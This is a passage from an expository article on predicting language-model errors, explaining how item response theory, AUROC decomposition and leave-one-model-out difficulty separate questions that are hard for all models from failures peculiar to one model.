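# Separating question difficulty from model-specific failures when predicting AI errors

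## Why predicting hard questions is not the same as predicting a model's errors

An error monitor is a procedure that scores how likely an AI model's answer is to be wrong. Some monitors prompt the model to rate its confidence, some sample several answers and measure how well they agree, and some read the activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. People need monitors because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and someone who cannot check every answer has to choose which ones to check.

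A monitor can predict a model's errors fairly well without picking up anything about that particular model. Most models fail on hard questions, so a monitor that recognises hard questions will predict many of almost any model's errors. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares this to a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who is often right without watching the student.

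Exam boards have long faced the same problem, since they need to distinguish questions that are hard in general from those that are hard only for certain pupils. Researchers now apply two of their methods to language models. Item response theory (IRT) estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a single table of answers. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks whether a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

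### Models, items and monitors

Both methods start from a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item (a single benchmark question or task). Each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a matrix of 1,348 models by 5,761 items, or nearly 7.8 million cells, from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A leaderboard keeps only the average of each row, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding the rest. This is a serious loss for the study of errors, because the row average doesn't show which items a model failed or whether other models failed them too.

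The focal model is the one whose errors someone wants to predict or explain. The reference population is the set of models whose answers define how hard an item is. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty as the share of the reference population that gets the item wrong. When they study a focal model, they use leave-one-model-out difficulty, which excludes that model's own answer so that its error isn't part of the quantity meant to predict it.

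Many monitors in the research literature are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, records the activations, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Activations carry signals about both the question and the state of the model. The training procedure doesn't favour signals about the model, so the classifier uses whatever lowers its training error.

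The usual measure of a monitor's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with a tie counting as one half. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

### How difficulty alone reaches an AUROC of 0.8125

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. The focal model gets 45 of the easy items right (90%) and 15 of the hard ones (30%). A crude monitor gives every hard item an error score of 1 and every easy item a score of 0, whatever the model does.

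The model makes 5 + 35 = 40 errors and gives 45 + 15 = 60 right answers. Pairing each error with each right answer gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs that the monitor ranks correctly.

| The error is on | The right answer is on | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hard item | an easy item | 35 × 45 = 1,575 | 1 |
| a hard item | a hard item | 35 × 15 = 525 | ½ |
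| an easy item | an easy item | 5 × 45 = 225 | ½ |
| an easy item | a hard item | 5 × 15 = 75 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 1,575 + 262.5 + 112.5 = 1,950, so the overall AUROC is 1,950 / 2,400 = 0.8125. Within the easy half and within the hard half, though, every item has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the monitor's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance among items of equal difficulty.

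Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule. Sort the pairs by whether the error and the right answer come from the same group, and let λ be the share that do. Then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups).

With the two halves as groups, λ is 750 / 2,400 = 0.3125, the AUROC within groups is 0.5, and the AUROC between groups is 1,575 / 1,650, or about 0.955. Bulut uses much finer groups, each made up of one model's repeated attempts at one question. A score computed from the question alone is the same for every attempt in such a group, so its AUROC within groups is exactly 0.5. If the data have only one attempt per question, as they often do, there are no pairs within groups and λ is zero. Even a high overall AUROC then cannot show by itself that a monitor carries information about the particular attempt.

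The overall AUROC also rises only a little when a monitor picks up information beyond difficulty. Suppose the crude monitor gains a second signal that correctly orders 70% of the pairs within each half, while it still ranks every hard item above every easy one. The AUROC within halves rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the overall AUROC rises only from 0.8125 to 0.875. A difference of that size between two monitors could also arise because one estimates difficulty slightly better.

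Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that probes on other models' activations predict a model's errors about as well as probes on its own. This suggests that real probes rely on question difficulty.

### The four parts of a right or wrong answer

What the crude monitor misses are the 5 errors on easy items and the 15 right answers on hard ones. A short equation helps to say what these might be:

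log-odds of a right answer = ability − shared difficulty + model-by-item term

Chance variation between runs comes on top, because the equation gives only a probability and each run is one draw from it.

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −0.85 at 30%. Adding or subtracting the parts on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

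Ability is the model's position on the scale, and it is the same for every item. Shared difficulty is the part of an item's failure rate that is common to the reference population, so it can change if the models in that population change. An equation with only these two parts is the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory. Under the Rasch model, the more able of two AI models is always more likely to answer any given item correctly.

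Actual models rank differently on different items, and the model-by-item term describes this. The term is positive where a model does better on an item than its ability and the item's difficulty predict, and negative where it does worse. For a model with ability 1 and an easy item with difficulty −1.2, the log-odds of a right answer without the term are 2.2, a 90% chance. A model-by-item term of −3 lowers the log-odds to −0.8 and the chance to 31%, making the easy item hard for this model.

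Luo and colleagues describe two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, that score 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. Yet OpenBuddy does better on questions about adjective order, and Smaug does better on logical deductions about three objects. Such differences in skill are only one source of the model-by-item term, which is a remainder that includes any repeatable cause the first two parts leave out. In the same data, two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, get nearly equal totals on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one is about 30 percentage points better where the correct option is A, and the other is about 35 points better where it is C. That looks more like a habit of choosing certain letters than a gap in knowledge.

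Chance is the hardest part to keep separate. The 5 errors on easy items fit two explanations. The model may have a 90% chance of answering each easy item correctly, so a second run would produce about 5 errors again, mostly on other items. Or it may always answer the same 45 items correctly and always fail the other 5. Only the second explanation involves model-specific failures, which are repeatable failures that the model's ability and the item's shared difficulty do not predict. The response matrix and AUROC from a single run are the same under both explanations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has this problem with benchmarks of AI agents. Without repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, its statistical model cannot separate the finest interactions from run-to-run variation. Repeated runs are the direct remedy. Pooling similar items also helps, since a gap of 30 points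 over a whole class of questions is unlikely to be luck even if the model answered each question once.

### Two ways in which consensus misleads

Shared difficulty reflects how models perform as a group, so it can mislead when the other models are right and the focal model is wrong. Bao and colleagues give an example from HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems. The problem says that the square root of x + 2 equals 2 and asks for the square of x + 2. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the wrong option. It was the only one of the eight reference models to fail, which gives the problem a difficulty of 0.125. When Qwen3-8B is the focal model, it should be excluded from the reference group, and the difficulty then drops to zero. A monitor based on difficulty would rank this wrong answer among the safest in the set.

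Bao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B seven rewordings of the problem, and it answered all seven correctly, so a monitor that looks for inconsistency across rewordings would have passed the original answer too. Whether this counts as a model-specific failure depends on whether the model repeatedly fails on the original wording, and one answer is not enough to tell.

Consensus misleads in the opposite direction when several models agree on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice item picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although for 98.4% of the items at least one model was right. Using stronger models would not obviously solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found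 that errors correlate more among accurate models.

When most models give the same wrong answer to a question, whether this does harm depends on having the answer key. A researcher with the key can see that most models failed and records the question as hard, so a monitor built on difficulty will rightly flag it. A user with a new question has no key and sees only that the models agree, as they also do on easy questions. If the user treats the majority answer as correct, the one model that got the question right will appear to have a model-specific failure.

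### Trusting, reviewing and rerouting

Someone who receives a model's answer can accept it, check it, or send the question to another model. Difficulty serves these decisions unequally well.

Predicting difficulty is often good enough for choosing which answers to review. In the example above, a reviewer with time for 50 answers who takes the hard half will find 35 of the 40 errors, against 20 on average for a random choice. If questions vary widely in difficulty and the aim is to catch as many errors as possible in limited time, a monitor that measures only difficulty provides most of the benefit, and the source of its score hardly matters.

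The monitor can fall short when it is used to decide which answers to accept without review. The 50 answers that the reviewer leaves alone contain 5 errors, and the monitor gives all 50 the same score. If the application tolerates only one error in a hundred, no threshold on that score can meet the requirement. The monitor has the same weakness when all the questions come from one narrow field and are about equally hard, because it relies on differences in difficulty.

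Rerouting needs more care because the best remedy depends on the cause of the error. If the question is hard for all models, another model of similar ability will probably fail too, so the question needs a stronger model or a person. If the failure is specific to the focal model, almost any other competent model will do. If the error was due to chance, running the same model again may be enough. A difficulty score does not distinguish between the last two cases, and it is low in both when the question is easy.

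Even when questions differ only in difficulty, the ones most worth escalating to a stronger model are those of intermediate difficulty, not the hardest. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the Rasch model. The gain from escalating an item is the difference between the two models' chances of answering it correctly. This gain is largest when the item's difficulty is midway between the models' abilities, and it shrinks towards zero as items get much easier or harder. With abilities of 0 and 2, the gain is 46 percentage points on an item of difficulty 1 but only 4 points on an item of difficulty 5, where both models nearly always fail. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two small open models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. GPT-5.4 was ahead by 33 points on the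 hardest band of items, 46 on the next and 31 on the one after that, but it was 6 points behind on the easiest. Each band except the easiest has only 33 to 37 items. The weaker models also scored 100% in the easiest band, so GPT-5.4 could not have come out ahead there.

Shared difficulty cannot help choose between models of similar strength, because it is the same for an item whichever model answers. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods for routers, programs that send each query to one of several models. They found that routers mostly learn which models are strong on average, and that the best routers stay 10 to 30 percentage points below an ideal router that picks a correct model whenever there is one. Luck in single runs explains little of this gap, about 93% of which remained on the benchmark where they took the majority result of ten runs for each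 model and query. Wang and colleagues looked for specialisation among 26 models and found it too weak to exploit in routing. The two results are compatible if models differ from item to item but the text of a question is little help in predicting where. In that case, a router that sees only the question loses little by relying on difficulty and average strength, and a monitor will probably need to read something the model itself produces to do better.

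## Estimating difficulty and ability from many models' answers

Showing that a monitor picks up more than difficulty requires an estimate of difficulty. The simplest estimate is the share of the reference population that fails an item. This works well if every model has answered every item, but benchmark data often have gaps, and then the failure rate depends on which models answered. A 50% failure rate among strong models indicates a harder item than a 50% failure rate among weak models. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. Lalor, Wu and Yu applied it to language processing in 2016, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied it to machine-learning classifiers in 2019.

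### The Rasch model

Written as a probability, the Rasch model is

P(right answer) = σ(θ − b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A model with ability 1 has a chance of 0.88 on an item of difficulty −1, 0.50 on an item of difficulty 1 and 0.12 on an item of difficulty 3, because the differences are 2, 0 and −2.

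The chances depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to the ability and to all three difficulties leaves the predictions unchanged, so the answers cannot determine the zero point and the researcher has to choose it. *Messier* (2026), which fits the Rasch model to AI agents' results on many benchmarks, sets the average ability to 0, but setting the average difficulty to 0 would work equally well. A difficulty of 1.2 from one fit therefore does not mean the same as 1.2 from another. If two researchers both set the average ability to 0, the one with weaker models will get higher difficulties for the same items. They need some items or models in common to compare the two scales.

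Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as on how many fail. That is a good reason when some models have not answered some items. But when the matrix is complete, the Rasch model they fit estimates an item's difficulty from the number of right answers, regardless of which models gave them, so it ranks items exactly as the failure rate does. Only the spacing between items changes. If all the reference models had the same ability, a rise in the failure rate from 50% to 60% would add 0.4 to the difficulty, and a rise from 89% to 99% would add 2.5.

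### Discrimination, guessing and several abilities

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(right answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

When an item's discrimination a is high, the chance of success rises steeply with ability near the item's difficulty. Once items differ in discrimination, which models failed an item affects the estimates even if every model answered every item, and which of two items is harder can depend on the model. For example, item A might have difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, while item B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2.

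| | Chance on item A | Chance on item B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability −1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Model with ability 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Item B has the higher b and is much harder for the weak model, but it is the easier of the two for the strong model. Researchers who use the 2PL to score a monitor should therefore compare the monitor with the predicted chance of failure at the focal model's ability, because b alone would understate what difficulty can predict. The 2PL also doesn't fix the unit of the scale, since doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

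The extra discrimination parameter seems worth including. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The "right" answer here is the behaviour the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

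A question's difficulty estimate, b, means little when its discrimination is close to zero, because calculating b involves dividing by the discrimination, which can then produce almost any value. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the 2PL separately to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Discrimination was zero for 5 of 193 questions in government and politics, 46 of 100 in abstract algebra, and 121 of 270 in high-school mathematics. On those questions, stronger models were no more likely to be right than weaker ones. Such questions need inspection before they are used to judge a monitor, and some may have a wrong answer key.

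The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for lucky guesses by adding a floor c:

P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

With four options, c would be around 0.25. If a is 1, the model with ability 1 then has a 0.34 chance of answering the item of difficulty 3 correctly, up from 0.12. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding the floor c improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, on only one of their eight benchmarks. No model more complex than the 2PL scored best on the stricter Bayesian criterion for any benchmark. But the benchmarks score free-text responses, so this doesn't settle whether guessing matters on multiple-choice tests.

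Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them:

P(right answer) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d).

The constant d serves as the difficulty term, though it is no longer a position on a single ability scale. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version with separate coordinates for visual and textual skill. In the safety data, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across benchmarks, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single scale fits these data poorly, partly because a model's truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly it refuses requests.

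The number of abilities in the equation partly determines which failures count as model-specific. With one ability, OpenBuddy and Smaug, the two models with nearly equal totals and different strengths, differ only in the model-by-item term. With a second ability for logical deduction, part of that difference becomes a difference in ability. Neither description is wrong, but a failure is model-specific only relative to the abilities in the equation. A single ability explains more of the variation in some subjects than in others. Takayama and Shimizu found that the first principal component, the single dimension along which the items vary together most, accounts for 64% of the variation in high-school psychology and 26% in abstract algebra.

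### From raw answers to estimates

Collecting models' answers takes much more computing time than fitting IRT models to them. For *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), running about 100 models on two multilingual benchmarks took roughly 280 hours on a high-end graphics processor and produced 568,900 scored answers. Fitting 159 IRT models to those answers took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. Researchers can also reuse published answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models, although each dataset in it covers only 11 to 252 of them. These datasets have many questions and few models, whereas most IRT software was written for school exams, which have a few dozen questions and thousands of pupils.

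The difficulty estimates also depend on which models make up the reference population. To cover a wide range of ability, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard's ranking into intervals, took one model from each, and added a few from the top and bottom. Their 12 models have between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the highest-ranked open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. That pool is sensible for comparing languages but would be poor for predicting the errors of a much stronger model. The information that one answer gives about an item's difficulty is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the answering model's chance of success. An answer from a model with a 50% chance therefore gives about 25 times as much information as one from a model with a 1% chance. If every model in the pool fails two items, the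 estimates cannot show that one would be easy for a stronger model and the other nearly impossible.

Researchers then usually drop items that every model passes or every model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these and unanswered items, which reduced their set from 5,255 items to 5,067. These items are a problem because, when every model passes an item, lowering its difficulty always makes the observed answers more probable, so the estimate falls towards minus infinity. Discrimination has a similar problem when all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, because the steepest possible curve then fits best.

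There are several ways to fit what remains. Takayama and Shimizu hold the item parameters fixed and find the best abilities, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best item parameters, then rescale, and repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing. Marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal one. It chooses the item parameters that make the answers most probable on average over that distribution, then estimates each model's ability. Sun and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters and so also shows how uncertain each parameter is.

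With few models, the fit needs regularisation, meaning a penalty or prior that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on discrimination and on the item intercept. On one benchmark, the top 25 items then kept 68% of their discrimination in a second half of the models, up from 28% without the priors. Restraining only one kind of parameter is not enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports fitting the 2PL to 15 models with a penalty on discrimination alone. The discriminations stayed reasonable, but abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the fit never converged. The Rasch model converged on the same data and reproduced the models' original ranking.

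The failed fit also had a higher likelihood than the Rasch model, as expected with twice as many parameters. A good fit to the answers already in the matrix is therefore weak evidence, and the better test is on models left out of the estimation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models at random 20 times, each time estimating the item parameters from 75% of the models and trying to recover the scores of the other 25% from short tests. For predicting errors, the natural test is to estimate a new model's ability from some of its answers and then predict whether it gets the remaining items right.

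### Leaving out the focal model and its relatives

Including the focal model's own answer in the difficulty estimate can greatly inflate the AUROC for predicting that model's errors. Suppose eight models answer 100 items, the focal model fails 20 of them, and exactly two of the other seven models fail each item. The leave-one-model-out difficulty is 2/7 for every item, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the focal model is counted, the failure rate is 3/8 on the 20 items it failed and 2/8 on the rest, and the AUROC rises to 1. The inflation is smaller on a whole benchmark, because items differ in other ways, and it shrinks as the pool of models grows. In a matrix of 1,348 models, one answer changes an item's failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

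The remedy is to refit the items without the focal model and then place that model on the resulting scale. Fitting takes little enough compute to do this for each model in turn. However, researchers often drop items that every model passes, and here that would remove the errors only the focal model makes, which are the most surprising ones. For example, every model except Qwen3-8B passes the square-root problem from HARP, so the problem would be dropped once Qwen3-8B is left out. A prior avoids this by giving such an item a low but finite difficulty. A researcher can also keep the item and record its leave-one-out failure rate as zero.

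Near-copies cause a subtler version of the same leak. Developers release a model in several sizes and versions, and others publish fine-tuned versions of it, so a pool can contain many models with the same ancestor. Suppose 12 of the 20 models in a pool belong to one family, and the whole family fails an item that the other eight pass. The failure rate is 60%. If the focal model belongs to the family, leaving out only that model lowers the rate to 11/19, or 58%, so its failure looks like an ordinary error on a hard item. Leaving out the whole family lowers the rate to zero. A focal model from outside the family, by contrast, appears to do well on a hard item when the item is easy for every model outside the family.

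Real pools often contain related models. The repeated-sampling study in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 12 models, including six Qwen models and five smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). Takayama and Shimizu used 6,544 model entries, far more than any other study here, but models derived from Mistral still formed a separate branch in their plot of estimated ability against average performance. They also warn that their standard errors assume independent respondents, which related models are not. A thousand fine-tuned copies of one model can make an estimate look very precise while adding little information about how other models would do.

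If the only goal is to catch errors, any available answers from sibling models are worth using. But to find out whether a failure comes from difficulty common to models in general, it is better to exclude the model's family from the pool, or to keep only one member of each family.

### How many models are enough

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the estimation methods on simulated data, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. They generated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Across 18,000 conditions, they checked how well each method recovered rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics. They compared marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo with two methods that scale better to large matrices,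 variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese neural network. Variational inference replaces the exact calculation of uncertainty with a simpler approximation. The pseudo-Siamese neural network uses one network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods still ran, but they could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. For anyone building a monitor, unreliable estimates are more dangerous than a method that can't run, because the software still returns a difficulty for every item. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied the neural method to 11 benchmarks using answers from only 12 models.

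The number of models needed depends on the IRT model, the prior and the use. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites a common recommendation from human testing of at least 200 respondents for a stable 2PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had nearly that many models and still needed priors. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the uncertainty of item parameters fell with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many models. The Rasch model needs fewer respondents. Sun and colleagues left out each of their 12 models in turn and judged the difficulties stable. This suggests that no single model had much influence, but it doesn't show that a different 12 would have given the same difficulties. They also ran each model up to 32 times per item, which reduces the noise in each cell of the matrix without adding respondents.

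Models' abilities are also often not normally distributed. In *Messier*, the fitted abilities have a skewness of −0.98, meaning a long tail of weak models. Families of related models can also produce clusters. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming no particular shape for the distribution.

Jiang and colleagues' results may even be optimistic, because data generated from an IRT model contain no letter preferences, memorised answers or other repeatable quirks that the IRT model leaves out. With real answers, these quirks can distort the estimates, in addition to the problems caused by a small sample.

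### Using probabilities when models are few

A small pool provides more information if the data include more than whether each answer was right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, some models provide the probability they assign to each option. A model that gives the correct option 0.95 and one that gives it 0.55 both choose it and get a 1 in the response matrix, but the second came much closer to an error.

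Takayama and Shimizu put these probabilities directly into the 2PL. In the ordinary fit, each cell of the matrix adds to the log-likelihood

x × log P + (1 − x) × log(1 − P),

where x is 1 or 0 and P is the predicted chance of a right answer. They let x be any number between 0 and 1. A model that reveals its probabilities contributes fractions, a model that doesn't contributes ones and zeros, and both end up on one scale. The method assumes that the two kinds of response have the same average for a given ability and item.

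In their simulations with 100 items, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers gave slightly more precise item estimates than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers. This is because a probability varies less from one reading to the next than a result that can only be 0 or 1. But when the simulations started with 100 models with probabilities and added some with right-or-wrong answers, the item estimates at first got worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight. The difference in noise was an assumption of the simulations, so the ratio of 50 to 100 shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

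The assumption of equal averages fit real data poorly. The data combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with right-or-wrong results from Stanford's HELM evaluations. For the 22 models in both sources, the HELM results tended to give higher abilities. Much of the gap probably comes from the way models choose answers. A model that always picks the most likely option scores 100% even if it gives the correct option a probability of only 0.55 on every question. Converting the leaderboard probabilities into choices brought the two sources much closer together. The same effect could bias difficulty estimates by making items look harder than they are when most of the answers to them are recorded as probabilities.

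Such probabilities are unavailable for many of the models people most want to monitor, either because the provider hides them or because the model reasons at length before it answers. The obvious substitute is to sample answers repeatedly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* fits a curve to the share of right answers over many samples, and its predictions correlate strongly with the observed success rates. Repeated sampling takes much more computing than reading one probability.

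### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

All the estimates so far define difficulty by what models get wrong. Difficulty can also be defined by what people get wrong, and the two can differ greatly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. The table gives the rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students, and the share of items that at least about 90% of the models solved.

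| Exam questions | Correlation with human difficulty | Solved by nearly all models |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% |

The second column partly explains the low correlations in the first. Three quarters of the medical questions were missed by at most two of the 21 models, so the order of difficulty among those questions depends on one or two failures each and will be distorted by chance. The low correlations therefore show that one scale is a poor substitute for the other, but not that models and students struggle for different reasons. The mismatch is also mostly in one direction. Of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by nearly all the models, but at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest in any of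 the four sets were missed by most of the models.

Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the students' results, especially among the more capable models. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus". It is evidence that the models share opinions about difficulty, not that they make the same errors. The ratings predicted what students find hard about as well as the models' actual failures did, with an average correlation of 0.28 for each.

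Older results were more encouraging. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) found rank correlations with human item parameters of 0.87 for simulated respondents based on GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4. Perhaps the weaker model did better because it made enough mistakes for the items to be ranked. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from later work that models preserve the human order of difficulty well on some tests and badly on others, and that their results are shifted and compressed into a narrower range. AUROC depends only on order, so the unreliable order would affect it but the shift and compression would not.

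Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, argue for measuring difficulty by human performance, because a measure based only on models' results mixes the difficulty of a problem with the weaknesses of the models. Their benchmark has 664 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, 339 of which have error rates from national cohorts of several hundred thousand students. These rates don't depend on any model's answers, so neither the focal model nor any one model family can skew them. If every model in a pool shared a weakness, a model-based scale would count it as difficulty, but comparing the models' results with the students' would reveal it.

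The human error rates predict model errors only moderately well. They explain 27% of the variation between items in the models' average accuracy when the models answer with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reason at length. The points that the examiners assigned to each problem explain 15% and 5%, respectively. For flagging likely errors, other models' answers should usually be the better guide to difficulty, and the human rates are more useful for checking what that model-based measure of difficulty reflects.

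The Korean rates have their own weaknesses. They come from the public education broadcaster's collection of test-takers' answers, since the exam authority doesn't release figures for single questions. Park and colleagues turned multiple-choice problems into short-answer ones for the models, so the students and the models faced slightly different tasks. The exam has also had different tracks and electives over the years, and a 40% error rate among stronger students indicates a harder problem than the same rate among weaker ones. IRT was meant to correct raw failure rates for such differences in ability, but fitting an IRT model would require each student's answers, and only the totals are public.

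## Finding the failures peculiar to one model

Once a researcher has a difficulty for every item and an ability for the focal model, the Rasch model gives the chance P of a right answer. The residual is the observed answer x, which is 1 or 0, minus that chance. Dividing it by the standard deviation of a single answer gives the standardised residual:

(x − P) / √(P(1 − P)).

For a model with ability 1 and an item of difficulty −1, P is 0.88. The standardised residual is about 0.4 for a right answer and about −2.7 for a wrong one.

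A single residual of −2.7 is weak evidence of a weakness peculiar to the model, because a model without one would still fail this item 12% of the time. A normally distributed quantity falls that low only about once in 300 draws, but the residual for a single answer can take only two values, and here −2.7 is the value for any failure. Over 1,000 such items, a model with no peculiar weakness should fail about 119, give or take 10 or so, each with a residual of −2.7. Sorting the failures by residual doesn't pick out the unusual ones either. Under the Rasch model, a failure's standardised residual depends only on ability minus difficulty, so sorting just orders the failed items from easiest to hardest.

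Now suppose the model has real weaknesses that make it always fail 50 of the 1,000 items. It will also fail about 113 of the others, for a total of 163. That is far more than the expected 119, so something is wrong, but fewer than a third of the failures come from real weaknesses, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The excess is visible only if the ability estimate comes from other items. If it comes from these same 1,000 answers, the estimate drops from 1 to about 0.63, and the Rasch model then predicts exactly 163 failures.

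### Separating weaknesses from bad luck

Take the items on which the Rasch model predicts the same chance P, and let p be the focal model's actual chance on each of them. If p averages out at P, then

P(1 − P) = variance of p across the items + average of p(1 − p).

The first term on the right comes from the model-by-item term, and the second is chance variation between runs. With P at 0.88, they add up to 0.105, however the total is divided between them. We cannot separate the two from a single run, because one answer per item gives only their total.

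Repeated runs show whether the model has an 88% chance of answering each item correctly or always fails the same 119. The table shows how many of the 1,000 items it should fail on every run, first in the former case and then in the latter.

| Runs per item | Failed every time, if each chance is 88% | Failed every time, if failures never change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 2 | 14 | 119 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 119 |
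| 5 | 0.02 | 119 |

Two runs are enough to show that the failures are mostly repeatable. Identifying the particular items that the focal model has unusual trouble with takes more runs, perhaps five, and accurate difficulty estimates. If an item's true difficulty is 2 but its estimate is −1, the focal model will fail it repeatedly because the item is hard for models in general.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance in single results, and chance variation between runs accounted for the rest. Estimating these shares requires more than one run, but two or three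 runs worked nearly as well as five.

Most of that stability is probably not model-specific, though. The other 15 models may also fail a problem that one model fails five times, and Zhou and colleagues did not separate shared failures from model-specific ones. A researcher could do so by subtracting each problem's leave-one-model-out difficulty before comparing the runs. Their benchmark also had few problems of middling difficulty for any given model, and they used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Both make a model more likely to pass every run of a problem or fail every run.

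### Chance within one model or frequency across models

Test theorists have long disagreed about what a probability such as 88% refers to. In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, Holland (1990) contrasts a "stochastic subject" reading, in which one respondent's answers vary by chance, with a random-sampling reading, in which the probability is a frequency over respondents of equal ability. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden imagine a test-taker, John, who has a 0.70 chance of answering an item correctly. On the first reading, John himself would answer correctly 70% of the time. On the second, John's answer is fixed, and the 0.70 means that 70% of people with his ability always answer correctly while the other 30% never do.

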